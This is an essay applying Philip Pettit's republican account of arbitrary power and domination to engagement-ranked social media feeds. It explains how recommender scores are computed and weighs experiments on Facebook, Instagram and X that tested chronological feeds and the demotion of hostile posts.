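# Engagement-Maximising Recommenders and Pettit's Test of Arbitrary Power

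## What Pettit means by arbitrary power, and how a feed is ranked

A social media feed is the list of posts that a platform shows a user. On most large platforms, a system called a recommender selects and orders the posts using predictions about each user. Two people who follow the same accounts can therefore see different posts in a different order, under a rule that neither of them chose. Companies usually build their recommenders to maximise engagement, which is measured activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time.

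Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher at Princeton University, has worked for about thirty years on a theory of freedom that applies to feeds ranked for engagement, although his usual examples are masters, husbands, employers and governments. The theory is called republican after the Roman republic, not the American party. It holds that a person is unfree when someone else has arbitrary power over their choices, even if the holder of the power is kind and never uses it. A company that ranks posts for engagement usually has no wish to rule over anyone, but its power may still be arbitrary, depending on what Pettit means by the word. He has changed his wording more than once since 1996.

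### The kind master and the doorkeeper

The standard example is a slave with a kind master. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the law lets a master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases, and even whip them, but this master mostly leaves them alone. If freedom only means that nobody interferes with you, these slaves are fairly free, and freer than a cruel master's slaves. If one of them studies the master's moods, learns to stay on his good side, and suffers less interference every year, then on this view his freedom is growing. Many people find that hard to accept, because the master can still do everything he could do before, even though the slave's life has improved.

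The idea is much older than Pettit. In *Keeping Republican Freedom Simple*, Pettit (2002) cites the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who held that the servant of "the best and gentlest man in the world" is as much a slave as the servant of the worst. If Sidney is right, the remedy is to change the laws and customs that let the master do as he likes, rather than to improve the master's character.

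The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. He insisted that every door must be open, including those a person has no wish to go through, since otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees, but adds a doorkeeper who leaves all the doors open and could shut any of them at will. The person walks through whichever door they like, but Pettit argues that they are not free, because they get through only for as long as the doorkeeper lets them. He calls the doorkeeper's power standby control, meaning control held by an agent who does not interfere but could if they wished.

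Berlin's prisoner example shows why engagement ranking can't be defended by pointing out that users have come to like what the recommender serves them. Liking the open door does not show that the others are open. The doorkeeper example shows why it is also no defence that the company has never demoted anyone's posts out of malice. On Pettit's account, users can be completely unfree even if the company has a clean record, because their freedom depends on what the company could do.

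### Interference, domination and basic liberties

Pettit's most recent definitions are in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a philosophy colloquium at New York University's law school. It defines a choice as a set of mutually exclusive options that cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. Another agent interferes in the choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Removal includes physical force and agenda-setting, which keeps an option from coming up at all. Replacement usually means attaching a penalty, since speaking your mind and losing your job for it is a different option from speaking your mind without penalty. Misrepresentation includes deceit and manipulating how a person perceives or understands what is in front of them.

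Rewards mostly fall outside the definition. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit reasons that an offer a person can refuse leaves the old option in place and adds a new one, which is to do the thing and take the reward. But an offer that nobody can refuse reduces freedom just as a penalty does, even if it is welcome.

Domination is subjection to another agent's arbitrary power of interference, whether or not the agent uses it. Pettit's 2026 example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. At election time the employer decides to let the worker talk. The worker says what they think and nothing happens to them, but they have spoken with the employer's permission.

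For Pettit, a dominator must be aware of having the power to interfere, but the dominated person need not be aware of it. Someone who has the means of interfering but doesn't know it has what Pettit calls a material power, which he denies is yet a power of interference. The dominated person may find out only afterwards that they were at another's mercy for a time, and on Pettit's view they were still unfree during that time.

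Pettit also distinguishes a power that exists from one that might come to exist. If an agent could interfere as things now stand, domination is present, however unlikely the agent is to act. If an agent might one day acquire the means to interfere, that danger deserves worry in proportion to its probability, but nobody is dominated yet. For a technology company, which case applies would often depend on mundane facts, such as whether a control for demoting a certain kind of post already exists and whether anyone at the company knows about it.

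Pettit reserves serious complaints about domination for the basic liberties, the choices a person needs secured to live as an equal in their society. His examples include managing your own affairs, communicating and associating with others, moving house and entering contracts. A basic liberty must be one that everyone can exercise at the same time, so addressing an assembled audience whenever you like does not qualify, though speaking under rules that give each person a turn could. The list also changes with technology and culture, so a free Roman needed different choices from the ones a free person needs now.

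That last point could apply to feeds, but it doesn't settle whether it does. If people in a society conduct much of their public argument, organising and news reading on a few platforms, then what they can say and find there looks like part of the liberty to communicate. If they mainly watch cooking videos, it is harder to see how a basic liberty is at stake. Pettit writes only briefly about media. In the 2024 chapter, Pettit accepts that equally free people may differ greatly in how far they can get their views into the mass media, but also that their freedom may call for some constraints on who controls those media.

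Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to the other because of the other's power to interfere. The test concerns reasons rather than feelings, so whether or not someone feels afraid doesn't determine whether they pass.

### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled" and back

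All of these definitions depend on the word "arbitrary", which Pettit examined in *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), published in Portuguese as *Liberdade como antipoder* (2010). In that article, one agent dominates another by having the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. "With impunity" means that the interferer faces no penalty and doesn't have to explain the interference to anyone. "At will" means that they can interfere whenever they please, without waiting for an event that would license it. When both conditions hold completely, only the holder's own judgment limits the power, and Pettit calls it absolutely arbitrary. He thought such cases were rare but partial ones were common, and gave the example of an employer who can fire people on a whim and suffer little more than embarrassment.

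Pettit's 1996 account also requires the dominator to be an agent, which can be a corporate body such as a company but not a mere system or network. Interference must be a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choice worse, so a firm with no ill will towards its users might not count as interfering.

A year later, in the book *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit gave the test that most later discussion uses, which Moen (2023) quotes in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*. An act of interference is non-arbitrary "to the extent that it is forced to track" the affected person's "interests and ideas". "Ideas" here means roughly the person's own opinions. On the same page of his book, Pettit says that arbitrary interference is free to ignore "what the interests of those others require according to their own judgments". An expert who acts on a theory of your good that you would never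 accept therefore fails the test, even if the theory is correct.

The word "forced" is easy to miss. In 2005 the philosopher Christopher McMahon, a critic of Pettit, left it out when he described acceptable government interference, on Pettit's account, as interference that tracks the citizens' common interests. Pettit replied in 2006 in *The Determinacy of Republican Policy*, where he corrected the phrase in a footnote to "is forced to track", because "tracking could occur fortuitously, not as a result of social constraints".

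Pettit's theory depends on this correction. Without the word "forced", a kind master would pass the test, because he tracks his slaves' interests very well for as long as his temper and his fortunes hold. A benevolent platform would pass too. Suppose a company adopted a ranking rule that gave each user what that user would want on reflection, because the chief executive thought it was the decent thing to do. Users would be lucky, but they would be in the slave's position with respect to that one decision, since the next chief executive could reverse it. Commercial pressure is a harder case because it comes from outside the company. It pushes the company towards revenue, and whether that also pushes it towards what users want is an empirical question that the definition does not settle.

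In the 2006 reply, Pettit also compares the non-arbitrary interferer to the sailors who keep Ulysses tied to the mast, restraining him on his own orders. The comparison is awkward for engagement ranking, because clicks may be closer to what Ulysses shouts when he hears the Sirens than to the instructions he gave beforehand. For Pettit, the interests that count are the ones a person is ready to avow, which is a fact about that person and needs no judgment about which interests are worthy. A government must be forced to track the interests its citizens share, while a private party must be forced to track the interests of the particular person whose choice it interferes with. A social media company is a private party, so by this standard a feed that serves its users well on average could still wrong many of them.

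In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit replaced the term "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled". Moen reports two reasons. First, people often call conduct arbitrary when it follows no established rule, but a power can follow its rules exactly and still work against those who live under it. Second, "arbitrary" hints at moral wrongness, and Pettit wanted a term that did not. The first reason is especially relevant to recommenders, because a ranking formula is about as rule-bound as a procedure can be, and so is not arbitrary in the everyday sense.

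In the book's example of controlled interference, Andrea gives Bob the key to an alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. When Bob refuses her one evening, he interferes with her, but on terms that she set. Simpson (2017), a critic of the theory, points out in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that if Bob keeps the key because Andrea irritates him, or even because he cares about her health, then his own will is in charge and he dominates her. In a line that Simpson quotes from the same book, Pettit requires "external checks that remove or replace the interference option", or that otherwise make it unavailable, so a resolution to behave well is not enough.

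Did the new word bring a new view? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats "uncontrolled" as a clearer name for the old idea, and the 2006 reply supports that, since it already described non-arbitrary interference as interference that the affected person controls. There may still be a gap between the two formulas in practice. A regulator could force a company to serve users' interests without giving any user a say in how. That looks like forced tracking. Whether it also counts as control by the users is less clear, and probably depends on how much say those users have over the regulator. (Some republicans, Frank Lovett among them, look instead to effective, publicly known rules.)

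By 2026 Pettit is using the word "arbitrary" again, but he warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference with a power of arbitrary interference. The first phrase is descriptive and means an unchecked power, which anyone can identify by looking at the laws, costs and procedures around it. The second is evaluative and means a power to interfere in an objectionable way, so nobody can apply it without first deciding which kinds of interference are objectionable. Pettit's theory uses only the first, and he thinks people who call his definition of freedom value-laden are confusing the two.

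The difference matters considerably for a feed. If a company can reorder what its users see however it likes and nobody can stop it, it has unchecked power, even if every reordering so far has been sensible and well meant. But to show that the company has a power of *arbitrary* interference, someone would have to argue about the merits of particular reorderings, and that argument might never end.

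Moen disputes that Pettit can keep values out, arguing that the line between controlled and uncontrolled interference depends on moral judgments. If so, people who disagree about what platforms owe their users will also disagree about whether platforms dominate them. Pettit was more hopeful in 2006, when he held that people with different values should in principle be able to agree on whether domination is present and disagree only about how bad it is. This report uses the descriptive reading because it at least gives an inquiry into feeds something to look for.

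Simpson argues that asking how strong the outside check must be leads to a paradox. Only other people can check the powerful, but people able to do so could also band together against any individual, and if nothing outside them prevents this, everyone is dominated all the time. Pettit replied in 2026, using the distinctions above, that people who might band together are not yet an agent with a power they know they have, and that a public able to check its government through elections and courts does not thereby have a plan for persecuting a neighbour. He also denies that safety has to be absolute. People can do without protection against trivial penalties, and social norms or the prospect of ostracism may be manifestly enough to deter some other kinds of interference. So whatever makes a power track people's interests need not be a statute or completely reliable, but it must be something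 other than the good character of whoever holds the power.

### How a recommender orders posts

The details differ between platforms and change often, but ranking a feed usually takes four steps. The platform first gathers candidate posts from the accounts a user follows and, on many platforms, from strangers whose posts resemble things the user has responded to before. This cuts an enormous pool down to perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand posts. Statistical models trained on the past behaviour of many users then estimate how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each candidate, such as liking it, commenting on it, sharing it, watching it to the end or hiding it. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight reflecting how much that action counts, and adds up the results for each post. Finally, it sorts the posts by their totals, from highest to lowest.

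The third step is the important one, and it fits on a line:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), taken over all the actions that count

Some platforms replace one of the probabilities with a predicted quantity, such as seconds of watch time. An action that suggests annoyance, such as hiding a post, can carry a negative weight.

An invented example shows how the weights affect the ranking. Suppose that only likes and comments count, with weights of 1 and 8, and that a user's feed has two posts to rank. The first is a friend's holiday photograph. The models give it a 30% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.30 + (8 × 0.02) = 0.46. The second is a quarrel about politics, with a 10% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a comment. It scores 0.10 + (8 × 0.06) = 0.58 and goes first. If the weight on comments is lowered from 8 to 2, the photograph scores 0.34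 and the quarrel 0.22, so the photograph goes first, even though the user's habits and the models' predictions are the same. The quarrel ranks first only when the weight on comments is above 5.

The models learn their predictions from data, and nobody at the company decides that a given user has a 6% chance of commenting on a given post. Engineers and managers do choose the weights, deciding which actions count and by how much. They commonly try several versions on a fraction of users and compare the results first, and their superiors can overrule them. If the company uses an automated search to tune the weights, its staff still have to choose what the search optimises. Users supply the behaviour that feeds the predictions, and some platforms let them mute topics or mark posts as unwelcome, but they do not ordinarily set the weights.

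A recommender's ranking objective is the quantity it is built to maximise. In the formula above, this is a weighted total of predicted engagement, but it could be something else, such as how users rate posts in a survey. Companies also tend to add rules on top of the score, such as filters for banned material or a limit on consecutive posts from one author. The usual comparison is the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without predicting engagement. Chronological order is also a rule that somebody chose, but it leaves the company far less to adjust.

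It is unclear what in this process could be a dominator. The 1996 article excludes mere systems, which rules out the models. The 2026 paper is a little more permissive. It counts anything as an agent if it can reliably bring about some effect across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of them, and arguably a recommender does this with engagement. But Pettit also requires a dominator to be aware of its power of interference, and a formula that adds up probabilities is not aware of having power over anyone. The company is a much better candidate. It knows that it can change the weights, and it fits what Pettit calls a plan-making collective, a body that forms judgments about new situations and decides what to do in them (his example is a local council working out how to reduce dangers to the public).

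### What has to be true of a feed

On Pettit's account, then, a company that ranks posts for engagement has arbitrary power over its users if five things hold.

- There is an agent that could interfere and knows it. This would be the company or the people who run it, since the model will not do.
- What the agent can do to a feed amounts to interference. Moving a post from the top of the list to the four-hundredth place would have to remove an option from someone's choice, replace it or misrepresent it. It is not obvious that it does any of these.
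- The choices affected matter enough to fall under the basic liberties, as choices about political speech and news plausibly do and a taste in dance videos plausibly does not.
- The agent holds the power at will, so that it can change the ranking when it likes, at little cost and without anyone's leave.
- No outside force makes the power track the interests and opinions of the users. This is a separate matter from holding it at will. Advertisers might hem a company in so tightly that it could hardly touch its formula, and the users would be no better off for it, because the constraint would be tracking somebody else.

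## Whether ranking a feed is interference: experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X

Suppose a user follows 300 accounts, including a neighbour's. The neighbour posts that the council will vote on Thursday on closing the local library. The recommender's models predict that the user is unlikely to like or comment on the post, and the recommender ranks it four-hundredth. The user reads sixty posts and stops. Nobody deleted the neighbour's post, and the user could have found it by scrolling on or opening the neighbour's profile. But the user never hears about the vote and stays at home on Thursday.

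A critic could say that the company's ranking removed, replaced or misrepresented one of this user's options, and so interfered with the user in Pettit's sense. The company could answer that it only influenced what the user read.

### Concealing a post

The case that ranking removes an option rests on agenda-setting, since the town hall was open on Thursday but the option of going there never came up. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes a 2011 line in which Pettit objects to a doorkeeper who can jam or "conceal" a door, as well as to one who can shut it. Ranking a post four-hundredth conceals the door fairly well without closing it.

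But this argument can prove too much. Someone who follows 300 accounts may receive more posts in a day than they can read, so any order will hide some of them. A chronological feed would also have hidden the neighbour's post if the neighbour had written it at four in the morning. If every order that leaves something unread removes an option, then chronological feeds interfere with everyone, and so do newspapers that put some stories on inside pages. A narrower reading seems better, on which an agenda-setter is someone who can keep a particular matter off the agenda. A finite agenda doesn't by itself give anyone that ability. The company could have it because it chooses the weights and the rules on top of them, but it would not have it merely by showing posts in chronological order.

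Replacement fits the reader's position less well. Reading the neighbour's post now takes several minutes of scrolling, which is a penalty of a sort, but Pettit does not ask for protection against trivial penalties, and searching for the neighbour's name is trivial. Searching only helps a reader who knows there is something to look for, though, which brings the argument back to concealment. The neighbour has a better complaint. Their followers had asked to hear from them, but ranking replaced the option of telling those followers about the vote with the option of posting a notice that most of them would never see.

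Misrepresentation may be the most promising charge against a recommender. Pettit treats manipulation as misrepresentation, which he says leaves you "forming your will in the dark". Capasso builds on this in *Manipulation as digital invasion*, arguing that a manipulator can misrepresent things using only true statements, for instance by narrowing the options a person sees without telling them why. Even if every post in a ranked feed is genuine, a user who takes the feed for a fair sample of what their friends are talking about will be wrong.

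How wrong users are depends on what they believe about the feed. Someone who knows that the platform picks posts for engagement, and allows for that, has few false beliefs about it. Capasso mentions 2017 research in which American college students often did not know that Google and Facebook personalised what they saw, but awareness has probably grown since.

Capasso writes about digital nudges, features of an interface that steer people without forbidding anything. According to Capasso, Pettit thinks there is no general answer to whether nudges manipulate. Pettit says the rule that makes people organ donors unless they opt out is not manipulative, partly because it does not distort the options that people value. That rule is public and the same for everyone, and anyone who dislikes it can opt out. A feed's ranking differs between users and can change overnight, so a user who wanted to correct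 for it would not know what to correct. Still, Capasso distinguishes manipulation from domination. A manipulative feed dominates its users only if they have no way to check or contest it, and by the same reasoning a company would not free its users from domination just by publishing how the feed works.

### The case for mere influence

The company's defence is that users can still search, scroll on, visit profiles, follow and unfollow, and on some platforms switch to a chronological feed. On this view, putting a tempting quarrel at the top of the feed adds something users are free to ignore, and Pettit holds that an offer a person can refuse leaves their freedom intact. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, a philosophy paper, also resists the popular argument that online systems influence people in ways they have little or no control over, drawing on evidence about targeted advertising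 and how people direct their attention.

Ranking a feed is only partly like making an offer, because users' attention is limited. An employer can offer a bonus without changing the rest of the wage, but a recommender that moves one post up moves every post it overtakes down one place. So the company cannot describe its ranking as purely additive. It can fairly say that moving a post from third place to ninth is very different from hiding it, and that what recommenders usually do is closer to moving posts than to hiding them.

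For Pettit's theory, however, it is enough if the company could adopt some ranking that would count as interference, whether or not its everyday ranking does. Hamilton relies on this in arguing that feeds dominate users without interfering in their lives. In one of Hamilton's examples, a person shopping online for an engagement ring has to browse in private mode so that targeted advertisements on another device do not give away the surprise. The shopper adjusts to the company's power before it is used, much as a slave studies the master's moods.

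The analogy works only if the company could perform some act of interference, and a general capacity to influence people does not obviously count as one. But a company that runs feeds could secretly add a rule that sinks every post about the library vote to the bottom of every feed. That would be removal by concealment on almost any reading of Pettit, and the company would do it with the same controls that produce the normal feed. It is uncertain how well such a rule would work on users who can scroll and search, but researchers have since tested something close to that.

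### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a set of experiments on its users. In the one most relevant to ranking, published in *Science* in July 2023, Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues moved randomly chosen users to a chronological feed and left a comparison group on the usual algorithm. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an announcement by the university's school of public affairs, puts the sample at about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had agreed to take part. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), they were American adults who had responded to survey invitations at the top of their feeds in August 2020. The experiment ran from 24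 September to 23 December.

People on the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms, and they liked, commented and reshared less. Iyer reports that they spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead. On Facebook, the share of content from sources that the researchers classed as untrustworthy rose by more than two-thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1% of the feed, and content from sources on the other side fell from 20.7% to 18.7%. The share from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences rose.

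By the end of the study, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters), how far apart they stood on issues, political knowledge, or whether they said they had voted. A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and also found no measurable effect on eight attitudes.

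Under Pettit's definition, ranking a feed can be interference even if it has little influence on users' opinions, because the definition concerns their options. The user who missed the library vote may think exactly what they thought before about libraries, the council and both parties. The effect on what people saw is therefore more relevant to interference than the effect on their opinions, and it was large when the researchers changed the ranking rule.

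There are also reasons to be cautious about the finding on opinions. Iyer lists several that the researchers gave, including that three months may be too short and that people on the chronological feed often saw posts from friends who were still on the algorithm, so some of its effects could have reached them indirectly. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's timeline, adds that ranking may change attitudes by changing what people choose to post, which an experiment on individual readers cannot detect. Meta's involvement is another reason for caution. The academics had the final say over what they published, and Meta could refuse research questions only on grounds of law, privacy or feasibility. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to watch over the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but still thought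 Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

After the election, Meta made 63 temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that these changes altered the comparison group's feed partway through the experiment and that the *Science* paper did not report them. Using a different dataset from Meta, they estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on the algorithmic feed fell by around 24% in a period that began on 3 November. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, which is the same as over two-thirds more on the chronological feed. A considerable part of the difference between the two feeds may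 therefore reflect Meta's temporary changes.

One figure can't simply be subtracted from the other, because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets that a ratings service had marked down, whereas the *Science* paper counted any post by a user with two or more reports against them. The temporary changes were also in place for only about the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks, and a surge of false claims after the election may have affected the estimate. Bagchi and colleagues mainly criticise the finding about untrustworthy content, although they think the criticism could extend to other results. The finding on opinions still stands as a comparison between a chronological feed and whatever ranking Facebook was using that autumn, but it is weaker evidence of how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's ranking in a normal month.

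### Turning the algorithm on and off at X

Almost everyone in the 2020 experiment had already spent years on an algorithmic feed when the researchers took some of them off it. If ranking has lasting effects, removing it for three months might not reveal them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X (formerly Twitter) without the company's cooperation. In July 2023 they recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and assigned each at random to either the "For you" feed, which X ranks and partly fills with posts from strangers, or the chronological "Following" feed. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

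Before the experiment, about 24% of participants used X's chronological feed and the rest used the algorithmic feed, which is the default. The researchers could therefore compare people they had switched to the algorithmic feed with people they had switched away from it.

Switching the algorithm on changed some political views. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who moved were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans care about, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, positively. Overall, their views on policy and current events shifted 0.12 standard deviations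 in a conservative direction, a small effect. Their party identification and affective polarisation did not change. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and Independents, although the sample is too small to be sure. Among the larger group who had started on the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these views.

Gauthier and colleagues favour the explanation that the algorithm's effects persist through the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first hundred posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3% more often. Users whom the researchers switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, which also changed their chronological feeds. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds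 of people who had been on the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not, whether or not people looked at those feeds.

No one in the experiment switched to the algorithmic feed and then back. Different people made the two switches, and those who had chosen the chronological feed for themselves may differ from the others in ways that a survey misses. Gauthier and colleagues mention a desire for control as one possibility. But the change in the chronological feeds is direct evidence that switching back would not have restored the earlier feed.

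On this point, the company seems to have the stronger argument against calling the ranking interference. A critic could say that the ranking altered the "Following" tab, which is supposed to be the option it leaves alone. The company could reply that the user chose to follow every one of those new accounts and can unfollow any of them in a second. The ranking changed the user's tab without taking anything away from them, much as a party host changes a guest's social life by introducing them to new friends.

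The treatment of news is a stronger example for the critic. On average, 27 of the first hundred posts in the chronological feeds came from news organisations, compared with 11 in the algorithmic feeds. Users had chosen to follow the organisations in their chronological feeds, but the algorithm replaced many of their posts in the top hundred with posts from entertainers, activists and other accounts the users didn't follow. Anyone who looked for the news organisations' posts could still find them on X.

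### Moving hostile posts up and down

The best evidence on whether people do go looking comes from Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in its final form in 2025. They built a browser extension that rearranged X's "For you" feed as it loaded, rather than comparing X's algorithm with another feed. A large language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

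The researchers ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds, because the researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts. Each experiment had a comparison group whose feeds the extension left in their original order. After three days of measurement without changes, the extension rearranged the other participants' feeds for a week.

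On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, and people who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and their margins of error extend almost to zero. Piccardi and colleagues liken these effects to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. People also reported feeling less angry and sad while scrolling when there were fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when there were more, but this had faded by the final survey. Neither change to the feed measurably affected how much people liked or reposted posts, or how much they used X.

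For Pettit's purposes, how the feed changed is more interesting than the two degrees. The extension deleted nothing. Participants could still reach the hostile posts by scrolling through several loads of new posts, searching for them, or visiting the profiles of the people who wrote them. Yet they saw 91% less of this material than the comparison group did. When the researchers asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants across all the groups said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that had not happened.

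Users could therefore scroll on, but doing so restored very little of what the extension had demoted. People don't scroll in search of posts they have no reason to think are missing. Some may also have been glad to lose these posts, or indifferent, in which case the low figure partly reflects their preferences. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. It does show that a small team with a browser extension could take most of one kind of political speech out of people's view without their noticing, and a platform has much better tools. Even if demotion on this scale doesn't count as removal, it has nearly the same effect on what people see.

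The researchers also determined the direction of the change. They used the same software to make some people's feeds gentler and other people's harsher, and judging by the survey, most participants could not tell. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's own algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation in 2023, and neither did Facebook's in 2020. The researchers' reranking, a different use of the same kind of control, had an effect within a week. An experiment on a company's current ranking measures how the company is using its power at the time, while Pettit's question is about what the company could do with it.

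### Small effects on whole populations

Small average effects are still a reason to doubt the more alarming accounts of what feeds do to people. The feeds in these experiments did not control anyone. If an algorithm moves the average user's views by 0.12 standard deviations, a particular user's views after seven weeks will depend far more on everything else in their life.

The same figures matter more to someone who can change the ranking for everyone at once. Suppose ten million people vote in a two-party election, all of them use one platform, and a ranking change makes one voter in 200 switch from the first party to the second. The other 199 can each truthfully say that the feed did not decide their vote. But 50,000 people have switched, which moves the margin between the parties by 100,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, since none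 of the experiments on Facebook, Instagram or X found an effect on votes.

Some political philosophers who study automated influence, meaning the use of AI to collect data about people and target them with it, accept that the chance of swaying any one person is low and conclude that individuals usually have only a modest complaint. They think the serious objection is structural, because a few people hold the means of shifting whole groups by a point or two, and the public cannot find out how well those means work. They add that even ineffective influence can do damage, because people who suspect that their fellow citizens are being manipulated have less reason to argue with them in good faith.

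This only partly fits Pettit's theory. He asks how each person stands towards those with power over them. If a company can hide posts from every user, every user is subject to that power, even if the company's chance of persuading them is low or zero. But no single voter chooses the outcome of an election, so a power to tip it is not straightforwardly a power to interfere in someone's choice.

A platform might also dominate people indirectly, by weakening their control over their government. For Pettit, a government's laws do not dominate citizens so long as the citizens control the government, and Capasso quotes his requirement that this be a control "that you share equally with others". A company that could move elections by a point would have a much larger share than anyone else, and even voters it never influenced would have slightly less control as a result. No platform has been shown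 to have this power, and the 2020 experiments are some evidence against it, at least for a switch between a chronological feed and Facebook's ranking.

### Whether the choices are basic liberties

Even if a company can interfere with what people read, Pettit treats the complaint as serious only when basic liberties are at stake. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas (2024) follows Pettit's account and proposes a test for technology: AI systems dominate citizens when citizens' basic liberties come to depend on systems that nobody can hold to account. The examples come from healthcare, finance, the courts and public administration. A person who does not get the medical care they need, for instance, may be unable to find work. Maas chose these sectors because most writing on digital domination had concentrated on online platforms, so applying the test to feeds means using it on a subject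 the paper leaves aside.

Maas's test is about dependence, and people depend on feeds to very different degrees. Gauthier and colleagues cite surveys showing that a quarter of American adults get their news mainly from social media and half get it there at least sometimes. Yet according to Iyer, only 3.9% of the posts people saw on Facebook around the 2020 election linked to political news. Piccardi and colleagues found that 32% of the posts their participants viewed on X concerned politics or social issues, but they used a much broader definition and had screened out people whose feeds contained hardly any politics. A typical Facebook user who also watches the television news does not seem to depend on the feed for their liberty to inform themselves, but someone whose town has no newspaper and whose council announces its meetings on Facebook might.

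People who post may have a stronger claim than people who read. None of the experiments measured what ranking does to people who post, even though speaking and associating with others are standard examples of basic liberties. Pettit requires that everyone be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time, which rules out a right to a large audience because not every post can be at the top of strangers' feeds. But everyone's posts can go to the people who chose to follow them, in the order they were written, which is roughly how a chronological feed works. A liberty to reach one's own followers could therefore meet Pettit's requirement.

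This liberty would be limited, since followers with 300 other accounts to read might still miss the post. It would give the neighbour with the library notice some ground for complaint if the company buried it, but would give none to a comedian whose jokes the algorithm had stopped showing to strangers. The neighbour's claim would be stronger in a town where people organise on the platform than in one where they put notices in the library window.

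## Whether power needs intent: the indifferent dictator

The recommender ranked the neighbour's notice about the library low because its models predicted few likes and comments. Nobody at the company meant to hide it. If the neighbour complained, the company could truthfully say that it had never heard of the library, had nothing against the neighbour and was only trying to show people posts they would respond to. People often accept lack of intent as an excuse, for instance when someone accidentally steps on their foot. Whether this excuse also answers a charge of arbitrary power depends on how much intention Pettit's account requires and what that intention must be about.

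### A road under water

In *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator*, the philosopher Frank Hindriks (2016) asks whether restrictions reduce people's freedom when they come from a ruler's indifference rather than ill will. Suppose a dictator wants a reservoir to supply the palace with electricity. The engineers warn that the water will cover the only road out of a mountain valley, cutting residents off from the market and the courts. The dictator has nothing against the residents and would not object if they had a second road, but does not care enough to pay for one. The dictator orders the reservoir anyway, and it floods the road.

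On the intention view, only constraints that somebody intends reduce freedom. The dictator wanted electricity and didn't care whether the road flooded, so the people in the valley have lost an option but no freedom. On the responsibility view, which the political theorist David Miller defended in 1983 and Hindriks also defends, a constraint reduces freedom if some agent is morally responsible for it. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs goes further in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He argues that freedom requires the means to do what one might want to do as well as the right to do it, so any constraint can reduce freedom, whatever caused it.

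| How the valley lost its road | Intention view | Responsibility view | Any-constraint view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator flooded it to keep people in | Less free | Less free | Less free |
| The dictator flooded it for electricity, knowing about the road | As free as before | Less free | Less free |
| The dictator flooded it for electricity and never asked about roads | As free as before | Less free, if the dictator ought to have asked | Less free |
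| A landslide that nobody could have prevented buried it | As free as before | As free as before | Less free |

Hindriks defends the responsibility view by appealing to respect. Berlin thought that deliberate restrictions are disrespectful because they show ill will. Hindriks agrees, but adds that restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful too. This seems right about the valley. It would be odd to tell the people there that they are still free because the dictator flooded their road out of indifference rather than ill will.

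Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argued in 2007 and 2008 that Berlin's point about the prisoner, who can't become free by learning to enjoy prison, supports defining freedom by what other people intend. Hindriks rejects their argument, and the valley example suggests one possible reason to do so. If the people there stop wanting to go to market, they still don't have their road back, whether the dictator flooded it from malice or for the electricity.

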